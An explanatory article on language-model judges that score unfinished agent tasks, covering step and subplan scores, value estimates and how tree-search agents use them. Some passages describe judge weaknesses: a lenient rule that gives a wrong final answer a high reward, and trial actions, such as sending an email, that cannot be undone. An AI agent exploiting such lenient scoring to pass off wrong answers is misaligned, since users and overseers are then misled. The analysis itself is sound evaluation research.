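# Language-model judges of unfinished agent tasks: scoring single steps, subplans and overall progress, and how far the scores can be trusted

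## What is being judged when an agent's task is only half done?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model pursues a goal by taking actions, such as clicking, searching or running a command. After each action it sees the result and chooses the next one, until it stops. Common settings include web shopping, office software and programming. Developers often want to know how a run is going before it ends, but most environments provide no measure of success until then, so developers ask a language model to act as a judge. The judge may be the same model that acts or a different one. Its scores can determine which of several courses of action a program pursues, when it repairs a plan and when it abandons a run. In training, they influence which actions the agent learns to repeat.

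Suppose a user asks an agent to find the cheapest kettle under $40 with at least four stars and add it to a wish list. The agent opens a shop's website and searches for "kettle". A step is one action together with what the environment returns, such as this search and the page of 300 results. A subplan is a short instruction that takes several steps. To carry out "filter the results by price", for example, the agent opens the filter panel, enters 40 as the maximum and presses Apply. A subgoal is an intermediate state that the agent has to reach on the way, such as a list showing only kettles that meet both conditions, or a signed-in account, which this shop requires for wish lists. The trajectory is the full record of the run, from the request to the last step.

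The judge works from that record, which is incomplete. *A Survey on LLM Test-Time Compute via Search* (Li, 2025) distinguishes the state of a task from the observation, which is the part of the state the agent can access. On a website, the observation is usually a page, while the state also includes the database behind it. If the cheapest kettle has just sold out but the results page still shows it as available, a judge can interpret the page correctly and still be wrong about the agent's progress.

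### The size of the unit and the standard of judgement

A micro-judgement is a verdict on whether a step or subplan did what the agent intended. A macro-judgement is an estimate of how far the whole task has progressed, or how likely it is to succeed from here. The terms "micro" and "macro" conflate the size of the unit being judged with the standard the judge applies to it, although the two vary separately.

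| Unit | Did it do what the agent meant it to do? | Did it bring the goal nearer? |
|---|---|---|
| Step: click "4 stars and up" | The list now holds only items with four stars or more | The right kettle is easier to find than it was |
| Subplan: "filter the results by price" | Every item on the page costs less than $40 | The list has shrunk and still contains the right kettle |
| Trajectory so far | Each action worked as intended | Most of what the user asked for is in place |

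The steps of the subplan in the middle row run without trouble and every remaining item costs less than $40, so the micro-judgement is yes. If the earlier search had wrongly returned kettlebells, the filter would still have worked, but the agent would be no closer to adding a kettle to the wish list. A subplan can also fail while the task moves forward, as when the Apply button doesn't work but the agent accidentally sorts a list of kettles from cheapest to most expensive.

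*Plan-MCTS* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a web agent that receives two scores for every subplan: a micro-score of 0 or 1 for whether the actions fulfilled it, and a macro-score between 0 and 1 for progress towards the user's request. Both scores apply to the same few clicks. *SeekJudge* (2026) describes a single judge for computer-use agents that assesses both the whole trajectory, which it scores, and each step, which it classifies.

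Some labelling schemes combine the two standards. In *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026), experts labelled 8,509 steps by tool-using agents as +1, 0 or −1. A step gets +1 only if it is correct and clearly advances the task. A correct step that achieves little gets 0, as does reasonable exploration. A mistake gets −1, as does every later step that depends on it, until the agent corrects the error or moves on to something unrelated. An agent that wrongly chose a $55 kettle and then successfully pressed "Add to wish list" would get −1 for both steps.

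*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides each desktop task into subgoals. For each step, annotators recorded which subgoal the step targeted, whether that subgoal was feasible, whether the step made progress on it and whether the step completed it. The paper measures progress on the whole task as the share of subgoals the agent has completed.

A macro-judgement can be expressed as the share of subgoals completed or as the chance of success, and the two can differ widely. With the right kettle on the screen, the agent has done perhaps four-fifths of the work, but if it has no password for the shop, its chance of finishing is close to zero. At the start, a competent agent has done none of the work but may already have a 60% chance of finishing.

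### State value, action value and advantage

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards, has exact terms for the chance of success. Let s be the present state and a an action that the agent could take there. The state value V(s) is the probability that a given agent will finish the task successfully from s. The action value Q(s,a) is that probability if the agent takes action a first and then carries on in its usual way. The advantage is the difference between them:

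A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

In *AgentPRM*, Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025) apply these definitions to web shopping and text games, calling the action value "promise" and the advantage "progress".

Suppose the kettle agent, facing its 300 results, applies the price filter in 60% of runs and then succeeds 70% of the time. In the other 40% it opens the advertisement at the top of the page and then succeeds 45% of the time. The state value is the average of these success rates, weighted by how often the agent takes each action, or 0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.60. An action's advantage is its success rate minus the state value, which is +0.10 for the filter and −0.15 for the advertisement. Opening the advertisement is therefore a poor move, although the run still has a fair chance of success afterwards.

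That last point matters when a program compares steps taken from different states. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from mathematical reasoning in which one step lowers the chance of success by 0.05 from a promising state, and another raises it by 0.20 from a poor one. A search that ranks candidates by action value alone keeps the harmful step, because most of that step's score comes from the promising state before it. When each action leads to one definite next state, the advantage is the value after the step minus the value before it, so a judge can score a step by estimating both values and subtracting. But errors in the two estimates can add up. If the value before the step is estimated 0.1 too high and the value after it 0.1 too low, an advantage of +0.10 comes out as −0.10.

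These numbers depend on which agent will continue the run as well as on the current state. An agent that never finds the price filter has almost no chance of succeeding from a page of 300 unsorted kettles. If an agent succeeds from almost any page, applying the filter has an advantage of about zero, because the agent would have succeeded anyway. Setlur and colleagues make this argument about the prover, their term for the model whose success rate defines progress. A very strong prover succeeds after both helpful and idle steps and a very weak one fails after both, so neither success rate shows which steps helped. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of methods for assigning credit to single actions, adds that these numbers also depend on the time limit and the success check. The question "How likely is this to succeed?" is therefore incomplete without these details. The prompt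 in *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) states how many steps remain and that "the same agent policy then continues", but the judge still has to infer from the record how good that agent is.

In principle, one can measure a state's value without a judge by letting the agent continue from that state many times and counting successes. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses such continuations from the start and end of a stretch of a trajectory and takes the difference in success rates as the advantage of that stretch. With 20 continuations from before the price filter and 20 from after it, the standard error of the difference is about 0.15, which is larger than the +0.10 in question. Reducing the error to 0.03 takes about 500 continuations from each page. The tester must also reset everything each time, including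 the shop's stock and the user's account. Zhang points out that feeding the same text to the model again does not restore the environment.

Xi and colleagues describe a common training procedure that labels an action 1 if any of several continuations succeeds. With eight continuations that each have a 20% chance of success, the label is 1 about 83% of the time, so it reflects whether success is possible more than how likely it is. A judge's estimate takes far less computation than either method, but it is a prediction, and its calibration (whether the stated probabilities match observed frequencies) has to be checked separately.

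### When the judge looks

Online judging uses only the steps so far, while hindsight judging also uses the later steps. An online judge can score an action before or after the agent takes it. Before the agent presses "Add to wish list", the judge must predict what the button will do. Afterwards, the judge can see the result, which may be a page with a password prompt. The judge prompt in *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026) covers both cases with an instruction to compare "observed or expected resulting states". Scoring beforehand relies on less information, but only it can prevent an action, which matters a good deal when the action sends an email or deletes a file.

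Liu and colleagues show how much timing can affect a judgement. Their main judge was JEV, a TypeSafe AI model that returns a choice or a score instead of text. They used a version from September 2026 and published in November. In one run in a simulated household, the task was to put a heated mug in a cabinet. The agent first put the mug away cold, then later took it out, heated it and put it back. The judge had to rate how much each action had contributed to the goal.

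| Action | Before its result | After its result | With the whole run in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the cold mug in the cabinet | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Go to the microwave | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| Open the microwave | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.76 |

The judgement got worse when the judge saw the immediate result. The mug was now in the cabinet, as the agent intended, and the score for this premature move rose to 0.90. Only the later steps made clear what the microwave was for, and seeing them partly corrected the scores. Putting the mug in the cabinet still scored higher than walking to the microwave, even though the agent had to fetch the mug back.

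Hindsight can also distort a judge's scores for earlier steps, especially when the question is about success. Once the judge knows how the run ended, "will this succeed?" has the same answer at every step. Liu and colleagues had JEV score actions from 462 recorded household runs, with the whole run in view. When they asked for the probability of success, JEV scored actions that achieved a subgoal only 0.05 higher than actions that changed nothing. When they asked whether the action had contributed, the gap was 0.36. All five other models in the study also separated the two groups better when asked about contribution.

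### Why a verdict at the end is too little

An outcome verdict says whether a finished run achieved the task. It is often the easiest verdict to obtain, because a person or a short script can check the result, for example by looking at a wish list. But it is of little use while the run is unfinished. A search over possible actions has to choose between branches before any of them is complete, and an operator who wants to stop a hopeless run after ten steps can't use a verdict that arrives at step 200. Computer-use runs have grown from tens of steps to hundreds, according to *SeekJudge*. The tasks that Wang and colleagues collected have 9.2 subgoals on average, each dependent on earlier ones, and a check of the final product gives a score of zero whether the agent fails at the first subgoal or the ninth.

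Training has a similar problem. In one software-engineering set-up that Zhang cites, agents took about 64 turns per task. If a single wrong call at turn 3 ruins the run, a method that spreads the final reward evenly also penalises dozens of sound actions. Scores for single steps can help, but only if they measure the right thing. Liu and colleagues trained a small agent, built on the 1.5-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5, in the same household simulation. It succeeded on 82.9% of tasks when they added JEV's hindsight scores for contribution to the final reward. An earlier paper reported 72.8% for the final reward alone. With hindsight scores for the probability of success, the agent succeeded on 69.3%.

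The practice of supervising steps developed in mathematics, where a model writes out its solution line by line. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, trained models to score solutions to school math problems by two standards. Under outcome supervision, every line gets the same label, which records whether the final answer was right, so the scorer learns to predict eventual success. Under process supervision, people mark the first major mistake, and the scorer learns whether the lines so far are correct. The choice made little difference to the final answers on these problems. When a scorer helped to choose among 96 solutions from a 70-billion-parameter model, 14.8% of final answers were wrong with outcome supervision and 14.1% with process supervision.

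Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, found a clearer difference on harder problems and with far more labels (800,000 on 75,000 solutions). Their process reward model was GPT-4 fine-tuned to score intermediate steps. They tested it by best-of-N selection, in which a model produces N solutions and the scorer keeps the one it rates highest. It chose a correct solution for 78.2% of the test problems and beat the outcome-supervised model at every N. The two models were trained on different data, so the team repeated the comparison with smaller models trained on identical solutions, and process supervision again did better.

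Agents inherited the method along with a difficulty that is milder in mathematics. A line of algebra is right or wrong, but a click rarely is. Even in mathematics, *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (2023) warns that the usual way of scoring an incomplete solution may overlook where it is heading. Xi and colleagues observe that an agent can undo a poor click at once with the back button, whereas Fan and colleagues stress that a mistaken email cannot be unsent. Closeness to the target page is not a sufficient test either, because an agent may have to leave a page to log in before it can post a comment there, as Xi and colleagues describe. The kettle agent likewise must leave the product page to sign in before it can add the kettle to the wish list.

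## How does a judge's score steer a search over possible actions?

An agent normally commits to one action at a time, so a poor early choice can spoil the rest of the run. A search program lets the agent try several actions from the same state and return later to the ones it passed over. The program stores the states it has reached as a tree, with the starting page as the root and each action as a branch leading to a new state. It uses a judge's scores to decide which branches to extend.

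### One cycle of the search

Many of these programs adapt Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from the Go program AlphaGo. Suppose the kettle agent is looking at its 300 results. The program first has the agent's language model propose several actions, such as applying the price filter, sorting by price and opening the advertisement. It then obtains the result of each action, either by carrying it out or by having a model predict it. Next, the judge scores each new state, and the program uses these scores to update the value of every state on the path back to the root. For the next cycle, it starts at the root and follows the most promising branch at each level until it reaches a state it has not yet extended.

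In Go, the scores come from simulated games played to the end, much like the repeated continuations described earlier. A language-model judge estimates the score instead. *Language Models can Self-Improve at State-Value Estimation for Better Search* (2025) describes a judge that writes a rationale and then a value that depends on it. The order matters because a language model produces text in sequence. As Li points out, a judge that answers "yes" before giving a reason did not use that reason to reach the answer.

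The usual way to pass a score back is to keep a running average. If a branch has an average of 0.6 after six visits and the seventh returns 0.2, the average falls to (6 × 0.6 + 0.2) / 7 = 0.54. To choose between branches, the program commonly uses a rule called UCT, short for "upper confidence bounds applied to trees":

UCT = Q + c·√(ln N / n)

Q is the branch's current value, an estimate of the action value defined earlier. N is the number of visits to the parent state, n is the number of visits to this branch, and ln is the natural logarithm. The constant c sets the weight of exploration. The second term is large for branches the program has rarely tried, so the program may choose a branch because its value is high or because it has had few visits.

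Suppose the program has visited the results page 10 times and c is 1. Branch A, the price filter, has a value of 0.6 after 6 visits, and branch B, sorting by price, has 0.5 after 4 visits. A scores 0.6 + √(2.30 / 6) = 1.22 and B scores 0.5 + √(2.30 / 4) = 1.26, so the program chooses B. If the judge overrates A by 0.1, A scores 1.32 and the program chooses A instead.

Such an error is temporary, because each visit to A shrinks A's exploration term. If the values stay the same, the program visits A twice before it switches to B. Two misdirected visits hardly matter to a Go program that makes thousands, but they use up a tenth of the search for a web agent that can run only 20 cycles.

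The choice of c determines how closely the search follows the judge. With c at 0.1, A would score 0.66 and B 0.58, and the program would keep choosing A for some time. This is efficient only if the judge is right about A. Li also describes a variant called PUCT, in which the exploration term includes a probability that a model assigns to the action in advance. Actions to which the agent assigns a higher probability then receive more visits.

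### From puzzles to websites

*Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023), the first well-known design, had GPT-4 both propose and judge partial solutions to puzzles, with no environment to act in. In the Game of 24, the player has to make 24 from four numbers by arithmetic. After each line of working, GPT-4 labelled the remaining numbers "sure", "maybe" or "impossible" three times per candidate, and the program kept the five best candidates. In May 2023 this method solved 74% of 100 games, whereas GPT-4 solved 4% when it wrote out a single chain of reasoning. For a writing task, in which a half-finished attempt is hard to score, GPT-4 instead compared five plans and voted five times for the most promising.

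The same researchers' crossword experiment shows how a judge can both help and harm a search. The program abandoned a branch as soon as GPT-4 declared any remaining clue impossible to fill. It got 60% of the words right and solved 4 of 20 puzzles. Without this pruning, it got 41.5% of the words right and solved only one puzzle. Yet the search without pruning had found the correct solution to four puzzles, but submitted only one of them because it had no good rule for choosing its final answer. The pruned search had failed to solve three of those four within its limit of 100 steps. GPT-4 sometimes ruled out a word because it didn't recognize it. For example, it took "agend", an obsolete word, for a misspelling of "agenda". The search never returns to a pruned branch, so it can't recover from such a mistake the way UCT can by eventually revisiting a branch with an unfairly low score.

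Later in 2023, the method moved to agents that act. Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models*, combined UCT with feedback from an environment. Their judge scores a state only after the agent has carried out the action and seen the result. The value of a new state s mixes two numbers:

V(s) = λ·LM(s) + (1 − λ)·SC(s)

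LM(s) is the language model's score after reasoning about the state. SC(s) is a self-consistency score, which is higher when the agent repeatedly proposes the same action from the same state. The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. If the judge gives the price filter 0.8, three of the agent's five proposals were to apply it, and λ is 0.5, the value is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.70. The self-consistency score helps guard against an erratic judge, but an advertisement would also get a high self-consistency score if the agent kept choosing it.

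The program then continues from the best new state until the run ends, and passes the final result back up the tree. If the run fails, the model writes a short account of what went wrong, which the program gives to both the agent and the judge in later attempts.

Zhou and colleagues tested the parts of this design with GPT-3.5 on 100 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require information from at least two Wikipedia passages. The full system answered 63% correctly. Without the written accounts of failure, it answered 58%. Without the language model's score, it answered 37%, about the same as the 38% they got by running an ordinary agent 50 times and taking the best run, so nearly all of the benefit of searching depended on the judge.

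These figures come from a favourable set-up, however, because the environment gave the program feedback on whether each final answer was correct. The judge only had to guide the search to answers that the environment could check. An agent answering a real user's question gets no such feedback.

*Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (Koh and colleagues, 2024) uses a simpler rule on websites. Its program runs best-first search, which always extends the highest-scoring state found so far. The judge is a multimodal model, which reads images as well as text. It receives the user's request and screenshots of the current and earlier pages, and estimates the expected reward, where 1 means a completed task. According to Li, the judge labels the run as successful, on the right track or neither, and being on the right track earns an intermediate value. The program averages several of these judgments,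 which gives a finer scale than three labels.

Best-first search has no exploration term. The program immediately extends a page the judge overrates, and it may run out of budget before it extends one the judge underrates. It also stops when a score passes a set threshold, so one inflated score can end the search on a page that shows the kettle, before the kettle is on the wish list.

### Scoring without playing to the end

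Continuing every promising branch to its end is expensive, and often nothing at the end says whether the answer is right. Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *MASTER*, raise both objections against earlier tree searches, adding that a reliable average normally takes more than 30 simulated continuations. Their program drops the continuations altogether. After each action, GPT-4 checks the main facts in the work so far. In a separate answer it then gives a score for progress, r₀, and its confidence in that score, c₀. Until a run through the branch fails, r₀ alone is the branch's value. When GPT-4 rejects a final answer, the program passes the score of that failed attempt back up the tree, and the value becomes

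Q = c₀·r₀ + (1 − c₀)·r̄

where r̄ is the average score of the failed attempts below the branch. Suppose the judge first gave the price filter 0.8, and a run through it then failed with a score of 0.2. If the judge's confidence was 0.3, the value drops to 0.38. If it was 0.9, the value is still 0.74. The program also divides the exploration term by the confidence, so it returns more readily to branches about which the judge was unsure.

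This works well if the judge's confidence is low when its score is likely to be wrong. Otherwise, the mistakes it makes with the most confidence are the hardest to correct. At a confidence of 1, failures below a branch do not change its value, however many there are.

Gan and colleagues tested variants of the system on 100 tasks from each of three benchmarks, running each test three times. The benchmarks included WebShop, a simulated online shop, and MBPP, a set of short programming problems.

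| Version, all with GPT-4 | HotpotQA | WebShop | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 76.0% | 80.0% | 91.0% |
| No fact check before scoring | 62.3% | 56.3% | 86.3% |
| Random initial scores | 23.3% | 15.7% | 74.3% |
| Ordinary agent, no tree search | 42.0% | 32.0% | 71.0% |

On two of the three benchmarks, the search with random scores did much worse than an agent that didn't search. A likely reason is that the search could expand the tree only about three times for a HotpotQA question and eight times for a WebShop task. Picking branches at random can easily use up these expansions before any branch reaches an answer. Random scores did less harm on MBPP because the agent could run its code against tests and use the results to decide what to fix next.

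The evidence for the confidence weight is weaker. Fixing the weight of exploration instead of tying it to confidence lowered accuracy by 6 points on HotpotQA and 12 on WebShop, but didn't change it on MBPP. Removing the exploration term did less harm than fixing its weight, which suggests that the fixed weight was too large for such a small tree. The system clearly saved computation, though, using about 11,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) per HotpotQA question, compared with about 185,000 for Language Agent Tree Search.

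Zhang, Ganapavarapu and colleagues, in *SPIRAL*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, go further and replace the environment too. One language model plays three roles. As planner it proposes an action, as simulator it predicts the result, and as critic it scores how well the action serves the plan. The reward for each action is

R = α·R_base + (1 − α)·ρ

where R_base is a basic check that the action is valid, ρ is the critic's score, and α was 0.5 in the experiments. The researchers call this reward "dense" because every action receives one, whereas a sparse reward arrives only at the end of a run.

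To test the critic, the researchers gave every action the same reward. They used two sets of tasks that involve planning a series of calls to software tools, one for everyday services and the other for AI models from the Hugging Face website. With Llama 3.3 70B in all three roles, accuracy fell from 98% to 88% on the everyday tasks and from 97% to 89% on the Hugging Face tasks. With Llama 4 Maverick, it fell from 93% to 74% on the Hugging Face tasks and from 83% to 79% on the everyday tasks, though the smaller drop was within the variation between runs.

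On the Hugging Face tasks, removing the simulator hurt performance even more than removing the critic's scores, and accuracy fell to 69% with Llama 3.3 and 55% with Llama 4. On the everyday tasks, removing the simulator hurt less than removing the scores. A critic needs some prediction of what an action will lead to, and on some tasks the quality of that prediction matters more than the scoring.

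### Absolute and comparative scores

Most of the judges described so far score one state at a time. The judge in *Agent Alpha* (Tang, Chen and Lan, 2026), a search program for agents that operate a desktop computer, compares alternatives instead. The agent tries up to five different actions from the same state, and a model describes what changed on the screen after each one. The judge scores all the resulting trajectories together, from −1 for harmful to 1 for complete or nearly complete. It is told to count only progress visible in the screenshots and to avoid ties unless the trajectories are indistinguishable.

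With GPT-5-mini on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, this system succeeded on 64.3% of tasks, compared with 58.0% when the judge scored each trajectory separately. Tang and colleagues attribute the difference to drift in separate scores, which can shift with small changes in the prompt's wording. If one page gets 0.7 in one call and a slightly better page gets 0.65 in another, the search follows the wrong branch. A judge that sees both pages at once can rank them correctly even if its separate scores are inconsistent. Li gives a similar reason for comparing pieces of writing, which is that it is easier to say which of two passages is more coherent than to say whether a single passage is coherent.

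However, a comparison can't reveal that every option is bad. If the agent has searched for kettlebells by mistake, a vote among five ways of filtering the results still produces a winner. With an absolute score, the program can go back when the score falls below one threshold and stop when it rises above another. It can also compare pages in distant parts of the tree, which the judge never sees together. UCT and best-first search need this common scale once they look beyond a single set of alternatives.

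Agent Alpha's judge compares alternatives with one another but scores them on a scale with fixed meanings. The judge may still apply the scale differently from one group to the next. The best of five kettlebell pages might get 0.6 because it looks better than the other four, while a useful page of kettles gets 0.4 because another page in its group was better. The program would then rank the kettlebell page higher. The instruction to avoid ties may also lead the judge to invent a difference between two equally good actions.

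*When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of these methods, describes systems that combine both kinds of information. One of them, LLaMA-Berry, adds a global ranking to comparisons between pairs of solutions. This addresses the problem of scale, but each comparison uses computation that the program could have used for exploring.

How a program passes scores back up the search tree can matter even more than how the judge produces them. Agent Alpha keeps the highest score found below a branch. When Tang and colleagues used the average instead, the success rate fell from 64.3% to 45.4%. That was below the 54.3% reached by a rival system, also built on GPT-5-mini, that didn't search a tree but made three separate attempts at each task and kept the best.

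The search uses the maximum score rather than the average because an agent needs only one path that works. Suppose one action from a page leads to a state worth 0.9 and four others lead to states worth −0.5. The average is −0.22, so averaging would rank this page below one where every action leads to a state worth 0.1. Taking the maximum gives the page a score of 0.9 and ranks it first.

Taking the maximum also favours states that the judge has overrated by chance. If five states are all worth 0.5 and the judge's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest of the five scores will average about 0.62. Later failures can't lower a branch's inflated maximum, so only the exploration term can move the search to other branches. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend the maximum for tasks with a reliable check, such as code with tests, and the average where scores are noisy. Agent Alpha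 did better with the maximum even though its judge was a language model, which suggests that averaging's dilution of good paths was the larger problem on these desktop tasks.

With GPT-5.2 and better settings, the system succeeded on 77.3% of OSWorld tasks. But searching is slow. In the tests with GPT-5-mini, the system averaged about 1,120 seconds per successful task, compared with 310 for the rival system.

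### When the program cannot go back

All these designs assume that the program can return to an earlier state. This is trivial in a puzzle, where the state is only text and, as Zhou and colleagues note, a program can restore it by pasting the earlier text back into the prompt. They list the need to go back as a limitation of their method in other settings. Li classifies reasoning and code generation as reversible, and websites as reversible only in some cases. A conversation with a person is not reversible.

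A program can return to an earlier page in a website task by restarting the task and repeating the actions that led there. If the page is ten actions deep, twenty returns take 200 actions, not counting any new ones the agent tries. The page may also have changed since it was scored, in which case the score applies to a state that no longer exists. Tang and colleagues name errors in reconstructing states as one of the three main causes of Agent Alpha's remaining failures.

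Simulation avoids the need to go back, but a simulator can only draw on the information its model has. Li points out that it can't supply private or up-to-date information. SPIRAL's simulator could plausibly describe a page of kettles, but it has no access to this shop's stock, so the critic would be scoring a guess about whether the right one is available.

Trying out actions to compare them is also a problem when some can't be undone. If the program carries out five candidate actions and one of them emails the seller, the seller receives the email even if the judge ranks that action last. MASTER has the same problem because the agent still carries out each action before GPT-4 scores it, even though the method skips the simulated continuations. The program can have the judge score irreversible actions before carrying them out, but the judge then has less information. Alternatively, it can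 limit the search to actions that only read information and leave the email until it has settled on a plan.

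## How can a subplan be scored for both completion and contribution to the goal?

A search over single clicks uses much of its budget on clicks that lead nowhere. A page listing 300 kettles has hundreds of links and buttons, and only a few help the agent. One remedy is to search over subplans, which makes "filter the results by price" a single branch of the tree instead of three levels of clicks. But an agent can carry out a good subplan badly or a poor one well, so a single low score doesn't show whether the program should retry the subplan or abandon it.

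Bad execution is common enough to need its own check. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao examined high-level planning, low-level execution and re-planning separately and found that execution was the main bottleneck.

### How Plan-MCTS searches

Plan-MCTS, which Zhang and colleagues published in February 2026, is a Monte Carlo tree search in which each branch is a subplan. From each page, a language model acting as planner proposes three subplans. The program picks one with the UCT rule, and an operator, also a language model, carries it out click by click. A judge then gives the two scores described earlier, and the reward for subplan p from state s is their product:

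R(s,p) = r_micro · r_macro

The macro-score measures progress and is the average of several estimates. The micro-score measures completion and is either 0 or 1. The reward equals the macro-score if the micro-score is 1, and is 0 otherwise. For example, if the macro-score is 0.6, the reward is 0.6 if the price filter worked and 0 if the Apply button did nothing.

A micro-score of 0 also triggers a repair. Using another prompt, a language model diagnoses the failure and rewrites the subplan with the same aim. If the original approach can't work on this page, the model looks for a different one. If the subplan was too large, the model keeps only its first part. The new version must take two to five actions. The program then updates the running averages on the path back to the root, and the planner proposes the next three subplans. In the experiments, a path could contain at most five subplans.

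The planner's prompt requires all three subplans to pursue the same immediate objective by different methods, such as the filter panel, a sorting menu or a more detailed series of small steps. Subplans that work lead to similar pages with similar macro-scores, so the choice depends largely on which ones the agent completed. If the objective itself is wrong, all three subplans share the mistake, and even when the macro-scores are low, the program has no better objective to try from the same page.

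### What the judge sees

For the micro-score, the judge receives the subplan, the agent's actions, and screenshots and text outlines of the page before and after those actions. It checks whether there were system errors, whether the agent performed the actions the subplan describes, and whether the page visibly shows that they took effect. If the agent sent the user an answer, the judge also checks that the answer contains information and isn't a refusal. It writes out its analysis before answering yes or no.

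The prompt leaves out the user's request. This keeps completion separate from contribution to the goal, because the judge can't pass a broken filter just because the page looks useful anyway. But the judge also can't check whether a final answer is correct unless the subplan repeats the request. Requiring visible evidence catches clicks that didn't register, but it could also lead the judge to reject a subplan such as "read the kettle's warranty terms", which may leave the page unchanged.

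For the macro-score, the judge also receives the user's request and the scores of the earlier subplans. It estimates how close the agent is to the goal and chooses one of five status codes, which the program converts to a number.

| Code | Meaning | Example from the kettle task |
|---|---|---|
| A | Success | The right kettle is on the wish list |
| B | Almost finished, with perhaps one or two steps left | The right kettle is on the screen |
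| C | On track | The list shows only kettles under $40 |
| D | Unclear whether the subplan helped | The agent has opened a buying guide |
| E | Stuck, in error or moving backwards | The shop returns an error page |

The prompt calls the result a state value, but the codes mostly measure how much work remains. The agent that has found the right kettle but has no password for the shop would therefore still get a B. The judge must also consider how much the latest subplan contributed and penalize backward moves, so it could lower the agent's score for leaving the product page to sign in.

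The rules are looser for a subplan that ends the task. If the agent's final message is relevant, the judge should lean towards an A, and it should give nothing below a B unless the message is completely made up. Suppose a user asks for the price of the cheapest suitable kettle and the agent reports $38, having missed one at $31. The message contains information, so it can pass the micro-check, and it is relevant, so it gets at least a B. The wrong answer then receives one of the highest rewards in the tree. This leniency may be meant to stop the program from continuing to search after a correct answer, but it makes the judge least strict when there is no later step to correct a mistake.

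The evidence for both scores is indirect. Zhang and colleagues measured how often the whole system succeeded, but did not compare either score with human labels.

### Results on WebArena

WebArena is a benchmark of 812 tasks on a shop, the shop's administration pages, a forum, a software-development site and a map. It checks success with its own tests, so a lenient judge can't inflate the final figures. Zhang and colleagues built four search programs in the same environment and ran each with two models.

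| Search program | Qwen3-VL-32B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search over actions | 29.3% | 45.5% |
| Monte Carlo tree search over actions | 29.3% | 45.8% |
| Beam search over subplans | 34.8% | 50.0% |
| Plan-MCTS | 38.8% | 55.3% |

With both models, Plan-MCTS succeeded on 9.5 percentage points more tasks than tree search over actions and took 28% fewer actions. Beam search keeps only a few of the best candidates at each level. Tree search outperformed it only when searching over subplans, by 4.0 points with Qwen and 5.3 with GPT-5-mini. On the map tasks, however, beam search over actions did better than Plan-MCTS with GPT-5-mini, solving 28.0% of tasks compared with 26.1%.

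Part of the advantage comes from changes other than the scoring. The operator in Plan-MCTS sees a list of earlier subplans instead of every earlier click, and when the researchers restored the full record of clicks, the share of subplans completed fell by about 10%. An agent can also score well without searching over subplans. AgentOccam, which works straight through a task, succeeded on 45.7% of tasks with GPT-4 Turbo, while Plan-MCTS later reached 39.2% with the newer GPT-4o. The two systems differ in more than the search, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of searching.

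### Removing one score at a time

The researchers tested what each score contributes by running versions of Plan-MCTS with only one score. The full system succeeded on 51.5% of tasks, used 28.3% of its search budget and took 7.8 steps on average.

With the micro-score alone, success fell to 47.6% and the average path grew to 8.9 steps, while budget use dropped to 13.7%. Every completed subplan earned the full reward, so opening a filter panel scored as high as finding the kettle. The agent got caught in loops of subplans that worked but didn't bring it closer to the goal. The low budget use fits this explanation, since the program is unlikely to explore other branches when every completed subplan gets top marks.

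With the macro-score alone, the program also succeeded less often, and its budget use rose to 51.3%. According to Zhang and colleagues, the judge gave credit for what a subplan was meant to do even when the agent hadn't done it. The program then kept extending branches that depended on the unfinished work. This happened even though the macro-score prompt includes the same before and after screenshots. The prompt also includes the subplan's text, which the judge may have treated as a record of what had happened.

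The size of these effects is uncertain. The researchers don't name the tasks or the model they used for this comparison, and 51.5% matches none of their averages for the full benchmark. Even if they used all 812 tasks, the difference between two independent runs would have a standard error of about 2.5 points, so a drop of 3.9 points could be partly due to chance.

The macro-only version may also have lost repairs, since a micro-score of 0 triggers them and the researchers don't say whether they kept that trigger. Removing repairs from the full system lowered success to 49.0% and raised budget use to 36.7%, so missing repairs could explain some of the waste. Repairs also worked better than giving written feedback on the failure and leaving the subplan unchanged.

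### When the gate is wrong

The gate multiplies the reward by 0 or 1, so its errors accumulate along a path. If the judge wrongly rejects 10% of completed subplans, the chance that five completed subplans in a row pass is 0.9⁵, or 59%, before any repairs.

Repairs can recover most of this loss if the judge's errors are independent. If the agent also completes the repaired version, and the judge again has a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting it, each subplan passes 99% of the time and five in a row pass 95% of the time. But the errors may well have a common cause. If a shop shows no sign that a filter is active, the judge may reject both attempts for that reason. A needless repair can also do damage. Clicking a checkbox again removes the filter, and writing to the seller again sends a duplicate message.

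A wrong rejection also lowers the scores of the branches above it. Suppose the program has visited a subplan once and given it 0.7. If the judge then wrongly rejects the next subplan on that path and the repair fails too, the first subplan's running average falls to 0.35. An alternative with a value of 0.5 now looks better, even though nothing was wrong with the first subplan.

Wrong acceptances are harder to notice because the run carries on. Suppose the agent completes 70% of its subplans, and the judge rejects 10% of the completed ones and accepts 20% of the failed ones. The judge then accepts 69% of all subplans: 63% that the agent completed and 6% that it didn't. About 9% of the accepted subplans are therefore failures, and a path of five accepted subplans has a 37% chance of containing at least one.

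A stricter judge lets fewer failures through but rejects more good work. Strictness makes sense when the next action is irreversible, such as placing an order, but less so for a filter that the agent can easily reapply.

### Product, sum or minimum

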